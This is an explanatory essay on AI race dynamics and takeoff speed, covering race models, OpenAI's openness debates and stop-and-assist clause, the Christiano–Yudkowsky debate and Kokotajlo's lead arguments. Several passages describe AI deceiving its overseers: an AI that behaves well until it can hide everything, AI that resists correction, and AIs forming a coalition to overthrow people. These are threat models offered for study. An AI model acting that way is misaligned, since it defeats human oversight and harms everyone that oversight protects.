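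In some cases, more information lowers the risk. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ at only 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if everyone knows everything. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Bostrom left this exception out of his book, where he wrote that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario.

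### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be so powerful that nothing built afterwards matters. That fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one, in which the second or third AI could still cause a disaster. In their model, each team also commits to one level of safety and then either succeeds or causes a catastrophe. The model has no smaller accidents that might frighten all the teams into being more careful, although a slow takeoff would probably produce some.

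In the model, all the teams are equally careful by nature and differ only in skill. The model can therefore show why a long lead might make any developer safer, but not that the world should prefer one developer to another. It also doesn't account for misuse, so a winner that controls its AI perfectly and uses it to rule everyone else counts as a success. Nor does it give any weight to people who aren't on a team.

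In the model, a given level of safety also slows each team by a fixed amount. If someone published a method that halved this slowdown for both teams in the example, A's lead of 0.3 would be enough for complete safety, so the method would help as much as doubling the lead. If harder alignment doubled the slowdown instead, the same lead would leave a 75% chance of disaster. In *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader argued that developers will need at least some kinds of safety just to make their systems work in the real world. To that extent, a team would gain nothing by skimping on safety.

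The finding about information also depends on the teams being unable to make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and they suggest joint projects and agreements as ways out of the race. Rivals who want to limit what they build need to know something about each other's work, even if that knowledge would make an unrestricted race worse.

### Bostrom's case for collaboration

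Bostrom recommended collaboration for much the same reasons. It would reduce haste, leave more room for safety, make violent conflict less likely, let projects share ideas about control, and probably spread the benefits more widely. He thought almost everyone had a selfish reason to agree to share the benefits, since the universe seems to contain more than one empty galaxy for every living person, and most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. If each side can count on a generous share whoever wins, it has much less reason to fear losing, which in the model means lower enmity.

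Bostrom didn't rule out a single project. He thought countries might run one together, perhaps with its scientists cut off from the outside world, and that it could well finish first if its rivals had to stay small to avoid detection. But a country might join only to take the results for a secret project of its own. There was similar distrust at the Reykjavík summit in 1986. Because the United States wouldn't even share milking machines with the Soviet Union, Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's offer to share American missile-defence technology.

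Bostrom also worried that a formal collaboration might speed up AI if it began too soon. For the time being he proposed a moral norm, the common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could apply this by promising to distribute any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year to everyone in the world. States could do the same if one country's output passed a very large share of the world's, such as 90%. He wanted people to make these promises early, while nobody knew who would win and the promises cost almost nothing. Keeping them could later be very expensive, and he accepted that the principle would eventually need specific terms that outsiders could verify.

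## OpenAI's move from open distribution to the stop-and-assist clause

In May 2015, the year after Bostrom's book came out, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so researchers and hold the technology for the world through a non-profit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

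Altman's reasoning resembled the Singularity Institute's, but Yudkowsky mainly feared that a well-meaning researcher would lose control of an AI, while Altman and Musk wrote more about who would own it. Their rival was Google, which had bought DeepMind, one of the strongest AI laboratories. Musk later complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

### Building it first and giving it away

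In June 2015, Altman proposed that the new organisation's mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people had AI. He also wanted five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

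From the beginning, OpenAI's founders therefore wanted both to build AI first and to distribute it widely. A developer can do both by giving the AI away once it's built, but sharing its research beforehand makes this much harder, because a richer rival can use that research to finish first. The founders also didn't plan to release everything. In November, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

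OpenAI's founders sounded less cautious in public. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil" if he used their work. Altman answered that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop an occasional bad actor. He was more worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared a similar answer for *Wired* in March 2016, writing that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep a bad one in check.

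This argument holds only if the AIs are roughly equal, they do what their owners want, and defence is about as easy as attack. Bostrom's paper on openness gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. If AI made such organisms possible, each additional person with access to AI would make a release more likely, however many good people also had it.

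### Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that Levy should have asked about a developer who neglects safety rather than about Dr. Evil. Alexander said he would be relieved to learn that Dr. Evil could use a superintelligence, because it would mean that somebody had found out how to control one. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident that it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

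Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he can skip years of testing. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers will join him and give him a lead. But full openness lets the least careful person in the world decide how fast AI advances. If Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download everything and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing it.

The objection depends on two beliefs. The first is that takeoff will be hard, meaning very fast. Alexander imagines an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. The second is that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both are true, testing is much less useful, because a developer can examine only the cow-level system and has to hope that its good behaviour lasts until superintelligence. By then the AI may resist correction. Alexander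 accepts that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

His evidence for a hard takeoff was much like Yudkowsky's. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that much of the difference between human and animal intelligence was just brain size, so researchers with a few basic principles might be able to reach superintelligence by simulating more neurons. But simulating more neurons takes more computing power. If the last step requires this, Dr. Amoral needs both Dr. Good's plans and an enormous number of computers, which few people have.

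Alexander also doubted that openness offered much in return for the risk. He argued that if AI advances slowly, a government can break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the American government had threatened to do with Microsoft. If AI advances so fast that a company could defeat the government before anyone noticed, there may be no time for other people's AIs to restrain it, and it would be foolish to give malicious people the research. His argument leaves out the cases in between, such as a takeoff lasting two or three years, when several AIs might exist but legislators might still be too slow. It also relies on a government to restrain the monopolist, so it doesn't cover a monopoly held by a government, which nobody could break up.

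### What "open" came to mean

On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI wouldn't magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to Alexander's post. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist. The sender's name is hidden in the published copy.

Sutskever replied the same morning. He agreed with Alexander that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

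Within three weeks of the launch, OpenAI's leaders had privately accepted that they would probably stop sharing their research. This weakened their original safety argument, which was that many AIs might restrain a bad one if everyone had the technology. If people received only the benefits, one organisation could still control the only powerful AI. That March, Brockman told *Wired* that OpenAI might withhold dangerous technology later on, but he still described many equally capable agents as a promising form of protection.

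Sutskever also favoured openness because it would help OpenAI hire people. For that purpose, he thought sharing everything was definitely right in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Before the launch, Brockman had made a related point to Musk, that entering the field as a neutral group was the best way to become a leading research institution. In February 2016, Sutskever wrote that the field lacked key ideas and that these came from top people. An organisation that believed this and had much less money than Google had good reason to publish, whatever it thought about takeoff.

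Sutskever never said how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, but he didn't need to expect one to take precautions. The difficulty was deciding when to stop publishing. In a slow takeoff, a laboratory can watch its systems improve and gradually publish less. In the hard takeoff Alexander described, a laboratory may have only a month between a harmless system and a superintelligence, and its rivals will already have the research it published earlier. A laboratory that takes a hard takeoff seriously therefore has to stop publishing well before the danger is visible.

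Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his paper. If advanced AI is still far away, most of what a laboratory publishes would have spread by the final stage anyway, so the laboratory could start open and close later. But being free to close later removes one of the main reasons for openness, because rivals can't count on a share of the benefits if the leader can reverse the policy.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, if publishing its research cut the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1, enmity would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 just to keep the leader as safe as before. Sharing the benefits while keeping the science private looks better, because it could lower enmity without shortening the lead. But rivals would have to believe the promise to share, and they have less evidence for judging it when a laboratory hides more of its work.

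### Whom openness helps

Bostrom also questioned whether having many AIs would make them easier to control. Thousands of years of competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. AIs that different laboratories build from the same published code might share a flaw and fail together. If a balance between AIs were useful, he thought a single developer might be better placed to create one, since it could make sure the AIs were equally capable.

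In a note, he gives a simple model of how openness affects small and large teams. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea that an AI needs, so a team of ten has about a 65% chance of finding each one. If the AI needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the individual to find them all. If other people have published four of the five, the team is only about six and a half times as likely to find the last one. Openness could therefore let a very small group build the first AI, the outcome that worried Alexander.

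If everyone has the ideas and progress depends on computers, openness mainly helps whoever has the most hardware. By July 2017, Sutskever had come to believe that hardware limited what AI researchers could discover. He expected the hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster each year for the next four or five years. He wrote that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI if researchers had the right algorithm. He thought they would find that algorithm within another two to four years. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

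Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that others could copy any published advance almost immediately, but only Google could use it at full scale. OpenAI's openness might therefore help the company its founders had set out to beat. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete, he wrote, continuing to publish might make things worse. This argument for secrecy differs from Alexander's and holds even if takeoff is slow and alignment is easy. OpenAI's growing need for investment later also gave it commercial reasons to publish less.

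### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI needed more money for hardware, so in 2017 its founders discussed turning it into a company. Musk wanted initial control but promised that it would end quickly as the board grew to twelve or perhaps sixteen members, which would leave him with about a quarter of the votes.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They said they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because thinking seriously about success had seemed arrogant. They objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had argued that they could always leave. They replied that once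 the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so leaving would give them little power over him. They told Altman that they didn't fully trust his judgement either and couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

Musk ended the discussions within minutes and left the board the following February. By then the founders were arguing about how to divide power inside a company that might own the only AGI. In 2015 they had hoped to avoid a dictatorship by giving everyone AI, but now they were relying on board seats and voting rules, which protect outsiders only if board members are willing to use them on the outsiders' behalf.

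In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI needed to keep the "moral high ground", partly by making clear that it was trying to build safe AGI and would not destroy the world in a close race to do so. He wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He believed that AGI could arrive within ten years and that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad terms, within three. If both estimates were right, there would be a few years to spare, but almost none if AGI came early or the safety work took a little longer than planned.

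### The 2018 promise

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). In it, OpenAI worried about late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without enough time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

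The promise reversed the usual argument for a leader. The Singularity Institute had wanted to be the careful leader itself, whereas OpenAI offered to help another careful project lead. OpenAI still intended to be at the front. The same Charter says that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough, an idea OpenAI repeated in a 2023 planning essay. It also expected to publish less of its research for safety and security reasons. OpenAI could therefore add to the race for years before the promise required it to stop.

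Suppose a careful project is three months ahead of OpenAI and twelve months ahead of a careless third laboratory. If OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing, the leader can spend almost twelve months on extra safety work, instead of three, without losing first place. That could prevent a disaster if the work takes six months. If the third laboratory is only four months behind, the leader gains just one month. The promise is therefore most valuable when OpenAI is the leader's closest rival by a wide margin.

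As with any lead, the time gained helps only if it is enough to finish the safety work, so the stop-and-assist promise makes most sense if OpenAI expects that work to take months or perhaps a couple of years. Brockman believed something fairly close to this in January 2018.

The two-year trigger in OpenAI's promise works only if someone can see AGI coming two years ahead. In the hard takeoff Alexander describes, a project might go from cow-level AI to superintelligence before anyone thought it had an even chance of success. But the promise is most valuable if progress is fast after AGI arrives, because the first project then has the most influence over what follows. If progress is slow both before and after AGI, the projects in second and third place matter more, and OpenAI might do more good by building a safe AI of its own.

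Under the race model, OpenAI could benefit from keeping such a promise. In the earlier example, a follower with a skill of 0.9 races a leader with a skill of 1.2, and enmity is 0.6. Racing is worth 0.2 to the follower. If it drops out, both teams do better, because the leader no longer has to cut safety and its success is worth 0.4 to the follower. But the follower is most tempted to break its promise once the leader has relied on it and slowed down to be completely safe. The follower could then re-enter the race and win with a safety level just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it.

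That temptation disappears if enmity is 0.3 or less, but at that level the leader's existing lead is enough for complete safety without any promise. OpenAI limited its commitment to projects that share its values, so in this model the promise would be easiest to trust when it is least needed. Real laboratories have less information than the teams in this example. A leader may not know that its rival is friendly, and a public promise from the rival, made years in advance, could help persuade the leader.

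The promise also leaves much undefined. OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether a rival shared its values or had a better than even chance, or how it would get the information to decide. A competitor close to AGI would have good reasons to hide its progress. The Charter doesn't specify what happens if OpenAI's own chance is just as high, if two careful projects qualify, or if the leader doesn't want help. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. OpenAI came closest to explaining what it meant in a March 2019 draft announcement, when it was creating a capped-profit company. It said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing.

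The Charter does not require OpenAI to stop competing with a project that is close to AGI but careless. Helping such a project might speed up a disaster, while competing with it might make it even less careful. Most developers can find some fault with their rivals' values or safety work, so whether the promise to stop and assist ever applies could depend on who is judged to qualify.

### What remained of it in 2026

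On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause wasn't among them. Euronews (2026) took its absence to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival.

However, OpenAI hadn't removed the clause from its Charter, and the full text was still on its website on 24 June. Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) had said in its public policy agenda that the five new principles guided its work. It was therefore presenting two sets of principles, and only one included the promise. Altman had committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles changed, but he didn't mention the clause. As of late June, it was hard to say how much anyone should rely on it.

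Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure serious safety problems were solved before it went further. This is broader than the 2018 promise because it includes governments and could apply when no single project is ahead. It is also much weaker, because OpenAI expects to collaborate but doesn't commit to it, doesn't say what would trigger it, and doesn't say it would drop out of the race. Such a collaboration might lead to a joint pause, after which each company could go on competing.

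Altman had also returned to the language of 2015. Euronews quotes him as comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and as proposing to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. In his principles, he wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". In 2015 he had promised open source, but he now means easy-to-use products backed by plenty of computing power. People who have the code can keep using it whatever the developer decides, whereas a company can change or withdraw a product. Access through products could spread the benefits very widely, but it gives people little independent power to check the company.

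OpenAI moved further towards a collective solution on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI also said it wanted many companies to succeed and didn't want a race with a "sole winner". It called for shared safety standards so that more cautious developers wouldn't fall behind. Under the 2018 promise, OpenAI would stop competing to give a careful leader more time. Shared standards would slow careless companies too, but would require a way to check that every company complied. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI admitted it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It would need much the same information to decide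 whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

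## The turn toward slow takeoff, 2018–2020

OpenAI wrote its stop-and-assist clause for a case in which one project comes close to AGI before the rest. In February 2018, about six weeks before the Charter came out, Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave reasons in his essay "Takeoff speeds" to expect several projects to be close together. The essay reopened the 2008 dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims but also expected a slow takeoff. People who doubted that one project could dominate often cited him, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay almost line by line.

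### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He measured takeoff by output because he thought AI that could speed up growth would have other large effects, including military ones. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. He thought AI that could produce growth of about 50% a year would arrive before AI that could produce 100%, probably years before. An economy growing at 50% a year doubles in about 20 months, so people would notice the change long before superintelligence arrived.

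Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to make. He also argued that the slightly worse AI would increase growth and military power almost as much. If so, the most powerful system would arrive when others nearly as capable were already in use, and its owner would gain only from its improvement over them. Christiano thought that even a chimpanzee-level AI, designed to be useful, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in 2018. It would be worth far less to someone whose rivals had one too.

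He also argued that if a developer could raise a billion dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half a billion would probably have paid for one that could transform the economy. Its owner would have had six months of enormous profits, so somebody should already have built it. Similarly, a rival could have spent less to gain a large military advantage earlier, then used it to take the developer's property. Yudkowsky objected that this assumes everyone can control the most powerful AI they know how to build. If alignment is hard, the owners of the weaker AI may not dare to use it at full strength.

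Christiano thought the best argument for a jump was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. An ability that isn't selected for can appear abruptly as a side effect, but AI developers will be working directly on usefulness, so it should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that humans still show that a fairly small change in design can produce many abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

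Christiano had shorter replies to several other arguments:

| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| AGI depends on one crucial idea that nobody has yet | This is uncommon in technology, and AI had so far depended relatively little on single insights |
| AI improves suddenly once it is general enough to learn anything | If generality is so valuable, developers will accept slower or costlier systems to get it early |
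| Powerful AI will be much quicker to put to use than earlier AI | AI of intermediate ability will take an intermediate time |
| AI will start to improve itself | AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is great at it |
| A developer may train a very powerful system in one go | Someone else will have trained a slightly worse one first |

Most of these replies rely on a weaker version coming first, and they are stronger the earlier it comes. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others and keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. By this analogy, a mediocre self-improver might come five days before a great one instead of five years. But the analogy doesn't settle the speed, which also depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1.001, the number of neutrons takes almost 700 generations to double.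 For AI, a generation includes designing, training and testing a new system, and nobody knew how short that could become.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano thought his basic argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until April 2020, provides a way to check this. It measures a jump by how many years early an advance came. If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 five years later is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

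The researchers studied 38 trends, from bridge spans to book production. In 20 of them, they found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to more than a century. Many of the older trends have so few data points that the previous rate is hard to estimate, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke with a well-established trend. Only 14 of the jumps of more than a century, in 12 trends, met this test, and ten events caused all 14. Grace (2020) reported the same ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* but counted 37 trends.

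Twelve trends out of 38 is almost a third, but the group had deliberately looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies. This supports Christiano's view that jumps are unusual, but it doesn't rule one out for AI. The two AI cases were the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018 and the error rate of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Neither showed a jump of more than ten years, though the researchers could compare AlexNet with only two earlier years of competition results.

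A jump in a technology also doesn't necessarily give anyone a long lead. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons increased the energy explosives released for their weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, though it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The Soviet Union still had its own bomb 49 months after the United States. Supporters of a single leader need to know how quickly others can copy an advance, which a graph of the best performance in the world doesn't show.

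### Why this weakened the case for one project

K. Eric Drexler, at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether there would be a single AI system that could give its developer a lead. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited range of tasks. Some of these services would help to develop new ones. Developers could then produce an intelligence explosion by automating AI research part by part, without any one machine rewriting itself. Many organisations could own the services, but one company or state might still own most of the important ones. Developers might also find it profitable to combine services into the kind of independent agent that Yudkowsky feared.

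If Christiano or Drexler was right, a careful project would struggle to use its lead decisively. A rival six months behind would have AI almost as useful, and so might the armed forces of several countries. The leader would also have less reason to expect a tiny group to decide the outcome. Much would depend on whether governments, companies and international bodies could agree on rules and enforce them against developers who were still competing.

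A slow takeoff would at least give more warning. Christiano expected that well before AI could kill everyone, it would become obvious that AI was going to transform the world. Policymakers would have some time to respond, and researchers could try different approaches to safety. An AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers can now fix a jailbreak in the next version of a model. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find every such flaw beforehand, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely. In a slow one, they could keep learning from the failures of weaker systems, whether or not they had a lead.

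Yudkowsky doubted that the warnings would help much. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well until it could hide everything, so its operators might see no small rebellion before a large one. He also doubted that governments would react sensibly to visible danger. He noted that during the Covid pandemic they weren't scrambling to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. If he was right, alignment would be harder even with steady progress in AI, and this would apply to the leader's systems as much as to anyone else's.

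Christiano thought even a slow takeoff would take only a few years, and he wrote that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance. One reader suggested that a slow takeoff might be more dangerous than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, the first safe AI only has to be strong enough to stop people from building an unsafe one. In a slow takeoff, it may have to compete with powerful unsafe AIs already in use, and any safety measure that makes it weaker could put it at a disadvantage. Christiano agreed that neither kind was simply easier, and that some plans would work in only one of them. A plan for one careful project to act decisively needs a fast takeoff, while a plan to develop shared safety standards as systems improve needs a slow one.

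Some people also saw slow takeoff as a reason to hurry. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that building AGI soon would be safest, provided progress was gradual, and links that view to people at OpenAI.

### Kokotajlo's lead in a soft takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's general picture, in which the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that case, he argued in 2019, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world. He thought a project that had aligned its AI might choose not to take over and run a world government, and might instead act decisively by helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

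Kokotajlo began with a historical argument that borrowed from chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed, while admitting he was no historian, that if nations had similar ratings for war, then several times in the past 300 years the strongest nation would have been 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if a 30-year lead would have been enough for such an advantage since the Industrial Revolution, and everything now happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

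The usual objection was that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't have to, because a project that keeps its discoveries secret can still use everyone else's published ones. If it makes slightly more discoveries than any other secretive project, it will know more than any of them, even if its discoveries are only a small share of the world's.

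The leader would have to keep its secrets for a few years. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with the technology, since the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader also might not have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors and parent companies already funded laboratories that lost money every year, as Google's parent company funded DeepMind.

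In his sketch of how this might happen, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The best one starts a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months about halfway through. He compared the six-month lead to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

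A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious problem and added a note to the original post saying that the argument had "made a big mistake". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, rivals need less time to close the same gap in ideas when everyone is discovering them faster.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose each leading project gains ten ideas a year, and the leader is three years, or 30 ideas, ahead. A decisive lead is 300 ideas, or 30 years of work at that pace. Then progress becomes ten times faster. If every project relies entirely on its own work, the leader speeds up three years before its nearest rival. Once both have sped up, its three-year lead is worth 300 ideas, just enough to be decisive. If nearly all the new ideas are public, both projects speed up together and the leader stays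 about 30 ideas ahead, a tenth of what it needs. The rival can now close that gap in less than four months.

Kokotajlo compares the first case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the second case, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the gap in seconds shrinks. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a widely shared takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

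Kokotajlo kept the rest of the argument. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that such leads were fairly common. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the important research at the beginning. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo pointed out that a company might not need to fight a government if it could take one over through lobbying and other political work that its technology made more effective.

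The correction also makes secrecy less useful to a careful leader, because secrecy protects a lead only if most of the leader's progress comes from its own work. A company that relies heavily on published research, as most did in 2019, can't gain a decisive lead just by keeping its own work secret.

### The 2021 exchange and Davidson's model

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and slow adoption would stop earlier AI from changing much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, makes little difference if approval takes most of the time. He also thought the dangerous system might be a strange prototype at the edge of the industry, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was. Companies could then spend trillions of dollars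 on AI without getting close to that system. In that case, the leader might have an enormous lead without knowing it.

Christiano found this implausible because the leading projects would already have tried the easy improvements, and heavy investment would make it hard for anyone to get far ahead. He expected AI to take over AI research gradually. At some point it would double the whole field's rate of progress, and the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the doubling times kept halving from 12 months, the entire series would take less than two years. But he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

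Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on and found very little. Yudkowsky's theory mostly concerned the last stage of AI development, so they could identify results that would support Christiano, such as AI causing world output to grow 10% in one year, but hardly any that would support Yudkowsky early enough for a bet to be paid. Christiano said that Yudkowsky therefore shouldn't claim recent advances as successes for his view. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had all surprised people who expected smooth progress. Christiano replied that AlphaGo resulted from a large laboratory entering a field where small teams had set the records, and that this would be much less likely once everyone was spending heavily.

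Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy tried to estimate takeoff speed from the resources that go into AI. It uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms, so halving the computing power an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of computers. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, and how quickly developers would get it. For instance, if it took 10,000 times as much and effective compute grew tenfold each year, takeoff would last four years. If AI helped research enough to raise that growth to thirtyfold a year, takeoff would last about two years and eight months.

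In Davidson's model, investment also accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, so early useful systems attract the money for later stages. If takeoff lasts about three years, his central estimate, a developer that began a year ahead could still have rivals well into their own takeoff before it finished. The model is of little use for assessing Yudkowsky's scenario, however, because it assumes that ability depends on effective compute. If AGI needs a crucial idea that only one project has, other projects' spending is a poor guide to how close they are.

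### How far opinion moved

Christiano wrote in 2018 that lots of people in the AI safety community strongly disagreed with him. One reader who commented on his essay said the discussion of chimpanzees had moved them toward expecting a gradual takeoff. Another moved the other way because they had expected better arguments from him. A third wrote later that his arguments had changed many people's minds, but gave no figures. A few comments from people who already followed the debate can't show what most researchers believed or whether the essay changed their views.

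Even leading supporters of the slow takeoff view weren't certain. In a later discussion, Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at 70% and Kokotajlo put it at 30%. Anyone who agreed with Christiano still had to plan for a 30% chance of a fast takeoff. People also remembered some of the evidence as simpler than it was. One reader remembered the work on historical jumps as showing that they hardly ever happened, then went back to it after two years and was surprised to find that it described several.

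Part of the apparent disagreement came from terminology. One commenter took MIRI's position to be that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of being developed, which allows for a takeoff lasting years. On this account, MIRI and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether something nearly as good as AGI would come first. Kokotajlo later rejected economic growth as a measure, arguing in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people would probably lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe before growth sped up.

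Kokotajlo also became less interested in decisive advantages. The disaster he now found most plausible was a version of one Christiano had described, in which AI systems throughout society fail together. Kokotajlo took this to mean that the AIs might form a coalition and overthrow the people in charge, which wouldn't require any one developer to be far ahead.

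## MIRI's move from decisive action to an international halt, 2017–2025

MIRI never adopted the growing view that takeoff would be slow, and it still thought alignment was very hard. But by 2017 it no longer wanted the first powerful AI to be the kind of Friendly AI it had hoped to build in 2008.

### A limited AI to end the danger

MIRI (2017) explained its new strategy in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. Nobody knew what the best future would be, so people would need a long, stable period to work it out. First, somebody had to end the danger that any of several projects might cause a catastrophe with AGI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was to use an AGI to develop the necessary technology. The AGI would carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. Its developers would give it only the abilities those tasks required, because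 extra abilities would make it much harder to align.

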